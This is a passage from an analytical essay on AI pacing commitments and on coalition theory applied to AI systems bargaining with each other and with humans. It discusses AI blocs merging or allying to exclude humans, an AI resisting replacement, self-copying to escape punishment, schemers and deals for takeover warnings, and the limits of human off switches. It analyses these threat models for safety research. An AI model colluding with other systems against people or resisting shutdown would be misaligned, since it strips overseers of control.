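Amodei also announced what Anthropic would do on its own. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that this wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the industry.

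The difference fits the theory of free riding. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If every rival had to wait too, Anthropic would lose little of its position even from a much longer delay.

Some critics think the steps are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI reaches dangerous capabilities after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days each time would add 12 weeks in total, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but objects that Anthropic's strategy is still to race to build superintelligence,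 which encourages others to race too. From the other side, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic.

### Which of these promises could anyone check?

Anthropic has given outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so they can see far more than a rival or a customer could. The promises still differ in how easy they are to check:

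| Promise | Who could check it | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Anyone, since releases are public | When the filters are good enough |
| Start training the next model no earlier than January | Evaluators inside the company | What counts as the start of training |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Evaluators who can read records of the model's use | Which models advance the frontier, and which research improves capabilities |
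| Follow the accord's controls and audits | Outside evaluators, if the companies admit them | How strict the controls must be |

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports another step, the transfer of more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. Evaluators could confirm the transfers but could not easily determine how much this slows Anthropic down.

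The 14-day wait is the hardest of Anthropic's promises to check. Suppose an engineer asks a new model to fix a bug in software the company uses for both safety testing and training. The records would show the request, but someone would still have to decide whether the work was allowed. Power meters and attested chips can't settle that, because the same computation can serve either purpose.

None of these promises depends on what other companies do. Anthropic could instead offer to wait 60 days if its main rivals did the same, with evaluators in each company confirming that everyone had complied. Anthropic would give up little if the others refused, and the offer would show who was unwilling. It would also look more like an agreement between competitors, which is what the consumers are suing over.

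Chinese developers are outside all these arrangements. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports Trump's warning that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. China called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a deal could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear treaties.

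Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on China. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban gave countries a reason to join because it stopped applying to them once they did. Export controls that stay in place whatever China agrees to may slow its developers, but they don't give China the same reason to sign an agreement.

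## Arguments about whether humans would be inside or outside

If AI systems bargain on their own behalf, they may sign agreements with one another and leave humans out. Few people who write about this risk use the theory of coalition formation, which supports some of their arguments and undermines others.

### Merging instead of trading

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares AI systems to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they must pay for bargaining and enforcement, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but adds the permanent cost of keeping the new company's staff working toward its owners' goals.

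Two AI systems might also avoid the permanent burden by building a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then handing over everything they own. They would have to check the new system only while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what code an existing system runs. Dai concludes that any society of AI systems might merge voluntarily into one. Minds that can't merge could rewrite themselves to share a combined goal, with a trusted third party confirming that they did. That process might stop at two blocs, because no third party would be left to confirm the final rewrite.

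A merger settles how the partners keep their agreement, but they must still decide who merges with whom and how much weight each partner's goals get. These are the usual questions of coalition formation, and a merger makes the answers irreversible.

A merger can also weaken the partners' bargaining position with outsiders. The two AI systems, A and B, produce 10 together, and the human faction, H, raises the total to 12. If A and B sign a contract and later invite H, the three split the extra 2 equally and H gets 0.67. If A and B have merged, only two parties bargain over the extra 2, so H gets 1. The theory also predicts that two well-informed parties will waste nothing. But H's share could still be small, especially if the merged system can threaten H.

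Different beliefs complicate a merger. Andrew Critch showed that an efficient joint system must shift weight toward the partner whose beliefs predict events better. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A thinks an event is 80 percent likely while B thinks it is 40 percent likely. A's weight rises to two thirds if the event happens and falls to a quarter if it doesn't.

### Systems that people can switch off

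Many AI safety researchers want people to be able to shut down or alter an AI system and any successor it builds. Dai pointed out in 2019 that such a system may be unable to merge with one that people can't control, because the controllable system's owners could later switch off the joint successor. If merging brings a large advantage, controllable systems would fall behind.

Judging by these models, a human off switch appears to be a bigger obstacle to mergers than to ordinary agreements. In Heitzig's model, full cooperation lasts even when any member can end it, as long as it then ends for everyone. Similarly, a partner could accept a human off switch if using it ended the agreement for everyone and returned the partner's resources. A merger can't return those resources, because the partners have already given them away.

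Critics of the merger argument doubt that AI systems will have explicit goals to average. A system's goals might be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can extract. Dai replies that the merging systems would only have to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals, and that systems whose goals are easy to isolate might outcompete the rest. Interpretability researchers can't yet isolate those parts reliably.

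Another objection is that software can escape punishment. Police can find a person who breaks a promise, but a program can copy itself elsewhere and carry on. Deposits and wrappers reduce this problem because they control the money at stake and don't depend on catching the program.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argues that AI systems' ability to coordinate will grow gradually and differ between systems. He expects people to hand over control when AI systems coordinate only modestly better than humans, so humans would never face a perfectly united group of AI systems while still in charge. People could also see coordination improving and respond. Barnett adds that powerful agents usually lose less by working within a legal system than by fighting it.

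Gradual progress would give people time to react, but it wouldn't by itself protect them from exclusion. In the majority game, two players can shut out the third without coordinating perfectly, as long as they sign a deal before it does.

### Coalitions by kind or by owner

Some people propose to control AI systems with different goals by playing them off against each other. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* argues that such systems would instead ally against humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argued in 2022 that humans can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligent systems, so twenty such systems with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. Supporters often point to the European powers, which fought each other repeatedly but still divided much of Africa among themselves.

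The opposite view is that coalitions would follow ownership or nationality. A company's AI systems run on its chips, have access to its secrets and depend on its legal protection. If they also share its goals, the company and its systems are effectively one player. The split between American and Chinese agents in GPS-BENCH fits this view, but those agents had instructions to represent human parties, so the split is weak evidence about systems with goals of their own.

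An illustration shows what might decide between the two patterns. Suppose two AI systems have different owners, only pairs can cooperate, and each pair splits its worth equally:

| Who pairs up | Each AI system gets | Each owner gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each AI system with its owner | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| The AI systems together, and the owners together | 5 | 2 | 14 |

Pairs by owner produce more, but the AI systems do better with each other. An owner can keep its system from pairing with the other AI system by offering it between 5 and 6 of their joint 8, which still leaves the owner at least the 2 it would get otherwise. But the system has to believe the offer. If it can fully rely on the other AI system and would get nothing from a broken promise, even an offer of 6 is worth accepting only if the owner is at least 5/6 (83 percent) likely to keep the promise. Coalitions by kind may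 therefore form because humans can't make believable promises, even when a mixed coalition would produce more.

Some AI forecasters expect rival projects to form two or three blocs of almost equal strength. The second to tenth strongest projects could unite against the leader, but the second to tenth strongest states could do the same and rarely do. A large alliance would also struggle to keep its research secret, so the leader could copy it. Skeptics reply that every project needs chips, energy and software from others. A project that refused to sell its technology would have less money to buy these, so the winning coalition might look much like today's world economy.

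The models give little support to the idea of equal blocs. Leaked research resembles a public good, and in Ray and Vohra's pollution model, no two coalitions are the same size and the largest contains more than half of the players. But that model assumes the players are identical, and AI projects are not.

A small human faction could be left out even if two blocs of AI systems were nearly equal in power. If the blocs hold 48 and 47 percent of the power and humans hold 5, either bloc could win a majority with human help, but the blocs could also join each other. A reader's comment on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compares this to a leader of a developing country who tries to play two industrial nations off against each other. The nations compete, but they understand each other better than they understand the leader, and they outmaneuver the leader. In the majority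 game, too, a weak player has no chance of being chosen if the two strong players are the only pair that can trust each other.

### What humans could bring

Human factions have several things that AI systems might want. Their courts decide which contracts are binding and who can own property, and their governments can grant AI systems legal rights. They own land, power plants and chip factories, and can physically cut off a data center. AI systems may also want the consent of workers, customers and voters, who could otherwise obstruct them.

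How much humans gain from controlling these assets depends on whether AI systems can do without them. In the example with A, B and H, the human faction gets 4 if nothing can happen without it, but at most 2 under most other rules. A state that controls the only suitable power supply is in the stronger position until someone builds another.

Competition between human factions can destroy this advantage. Suppose A and B need a host country to produce 12, and either of two countries will do. Every division in the core then gives both countries nothing, because A and B can switch to the other country if one asks for a share. Under some bargaining rules, the chosen host would get a good share and the other nothing. The two countries would do better if they bargained as a single party.

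### Rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose granting AI systems rights to reduce the risk of war with humans. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company that finds its system's goals only partly right will want to replace it, which gives the system a reason to resist. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other, although both would be better off at peace. Penalties don't deter a system that already expects to be shut down, and a promise never to shut it down isn't credible because people could gain by breaking it later.

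Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. No court could enforce a peace treaty between humans and AI systems, since a successful attack would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cure. If both sides expect to make many such bargains, they would lose that future trade by going to war. This turns the prisoner's dilemma between them into a stag hunt, in which peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. Granting AI systems these rights signals that people intend to choose peace.

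War also destroys resources. In one of their examples, it destroys 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side therefore expects 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gives each of them more than that. The same reasoning allows very unequal settlements. If the AI side had a 90 percent chance of winning, it would expect 72 percent from a war and humans would expect 8 percent. Humans would then prefer peace even if they got only slightly more than 8 percent.

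AI systems and people can keep trading after AI systems become better than people at everything. Suppose an AI system can do either 100 units of research or 10 repairs in an hour. Each repair it does means 10 fewer units of research, so it gains by paying a person anything less than that to do the repair. If only its research becomes ten times faster, that limit rises to 100 units. But trade fails if the energy that people need to live would be worth more to the AI system than their work. In an online discussion of the proposal *AI rights for human safety*, one of its two authors concedes that there are no guarantees once no mutually beneficial trade is possible.

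Salib and Goldstein think rights make a difference only for moderately powerful systems. Weaker systems can't threaten humanity, and much stronger ones would gain nothing from peace. But a moderately powerful system could use its earnings to become much stronger, so Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would also deny AI systems the rights to reproduce and to full privacy.

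Salib and Goldstein's model has only two players, humans and AI systems, so it leaves out the main problem coalition theory raises. A right to make contracts would also help two AI systems enforce an agreement that excludes people. They acknowledge part of this problem when they warn that a system able to coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have a reason to keep the peace. Courts could refuse to enforce agreements that exclude people, but software might enforce them anyway.

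### Offers that an AI system could believe

Contract rights are of little use to a party that can't tell whether an offer is real. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden (2025) explains that people control what AI systems see and remember, and often test them in made-up situations. Finnveden suggests three policies:

- Companies don't deceive AI systems about the kinds of deals they may later want to make honestly.
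- Companies choose a special string of text, use it only with true statements and block users from entering it.
- Companies compensate AI systems that are worse off for having helped people, especially if people deceived them.

The first policy would prevent some useful safety tests, such as checking how a system responds to a fake payment for admitting bad behavior. The second restricts testing less, but a system must be able to recognize the right string. The third may require companies to store large amounts of data until they can work out what they owe.

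Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for a company. Only designated staff could use the special text, the company would log every use, and a compliance officer would report each quarter. The draft notes that no law protects AI systems from fraud. It leaves open which commitments would be firm and how the company could change them, both of which would matter to a system deciding whether to trust the company.

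*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* discusses how a generous enough offer can make up for human promises that are not perfectly reliable. Suppose an AI system has a 5 percent chance of seizing everything and cares only about its average result. A promise of slightly more than 5 percent of everything would satisfy it if it were certain that people would keep their word. If it thinks they will do so only half the time, they must promise more than 10 percent. An AI company has no authority to promise this on behalf of humanity, and people might later take back what they gave. The paper therefore favors deals that both sides can complete quickly, such as trading evidence of misbehavior that people can check at once for a payment they can't reverse.

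Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical case in which an early AI system with bad goals never tries to take over, and people never discover its goals. They then deploy a more capable system, which leads to an AI takeover. Under a deal, the early system could have warned them. This would be a coalition of humans and one AI system against another. It makes sense for the early system because it can't be sure that its successors will share its goals. That uncertainty is also a reason to doubt that AI systems will always form coalitions with each other rather than with humans.

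There is little evidence about whether paying AI systems works. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of misleading them. In one version, they also offered up to $4,000 for causes the model chose if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, but the money had no more effect than a chance to raise its objection with Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic. It is also unclear whether a deal with one copy of a model binds the others, and paying for evidence of past scheming could encourage a system to scheme and keep the evidence to sell.

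### Trade between value systems

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, is more hopeful about trade between groups with different values. Suppose most people want a pleasant society in our galaxy, while a small group wants to create as much happiness as possible everywhere else. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make such bargains easier by finding them and writing unbreakable contracts.

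Compromise can also be better than a fight for control. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, one side wants to protect nature and the other wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Each expects 50 from a winner-takes-all fight. If they instead agree to reduce suffering by the methods that disturb nature least, each gets 60 for certain.

These gains shrink when both sides always want more of the same resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect little trade between two groups that each want to fill the universe with something different, because every galaxy one group gets is a loss to the other. Many human wishes are easier to satisfy, so a small share might be enough. However, a human faction with modest needs would have to prove in advance that it will accept a small share, or A and B might exclude it.

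Unbreakable contracts also make threats more credible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob pays. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that carrying out even a few threats could cancel much of the value of trade, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness. They doubt that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevents threats. Their warning fits the calculation of threat values, in which a party can belong to a fully efficient coalition and still end up with a negative payoff. Majority rule wouldn't necessarily help, since a majority could ban what a minority values most.

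### Remedies and their costs

Humans could try to join an agreement before AI systems sign one among themselves. In Heitzig's version of the A, B and H example, the human faction gets much more if all three sign together than if A and B sign first. An early agreement protects humans best if nobody can change it without their consent. But it would commit humans before they know what AI systems will be able to do, and could start a race to commit. It also wouldn't bind systems that don't exist yet. Joining early isn't always an advantage, since in the clean-air game the player who stays out does best.

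A veto would also give humans a larger share, but A and B would have good reason to find a way around it. A veto holder can make extreme demands, which can lead to the long deadlocks in Miettinen and Vanberg's model. Giving every country its own veto would probably make this worse.

Humans could also appoint an AI delegate whose promises other systems can check. This would help if AI systems excluded people only because they couldn't verify human promises. A delegate could also prove that it will accept a modest share, so that A and B gain by including it. But people would lose some control, because the delegate's promises are credible only if they can't replace it whenever they like, and they would then have to live with its mistakes. Limiting its authority to a fixed budget, backed by a deposit, would reduce the risk but also limit what it could promise. Too much openness can also do harm,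 as it did to the weaker player in the trading game.

A ban on exclusive deals would address the problem most directly. Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure amounts to such a ban, and A and B would have little reason to break it. But when the core is empty, some players would gain by signing exclusive deals secretly. Regulators would then have to detect private agreements between AI systems anywhere, which is among the hardest things to verify. A strict ban would also block many harmless two-party contracts.

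A milder rule would let any two parties sign but require them to admit others later on terms fixed in advance. If A and B had to admit H for a share of 1, they would get 5.5 each, more than the 5 each they would get by excluding it. They would accept such a rule only while H adds more than it takes. If H added just 0.5, they would together lose 0.5 by admitting it, and someone would have to force them to.
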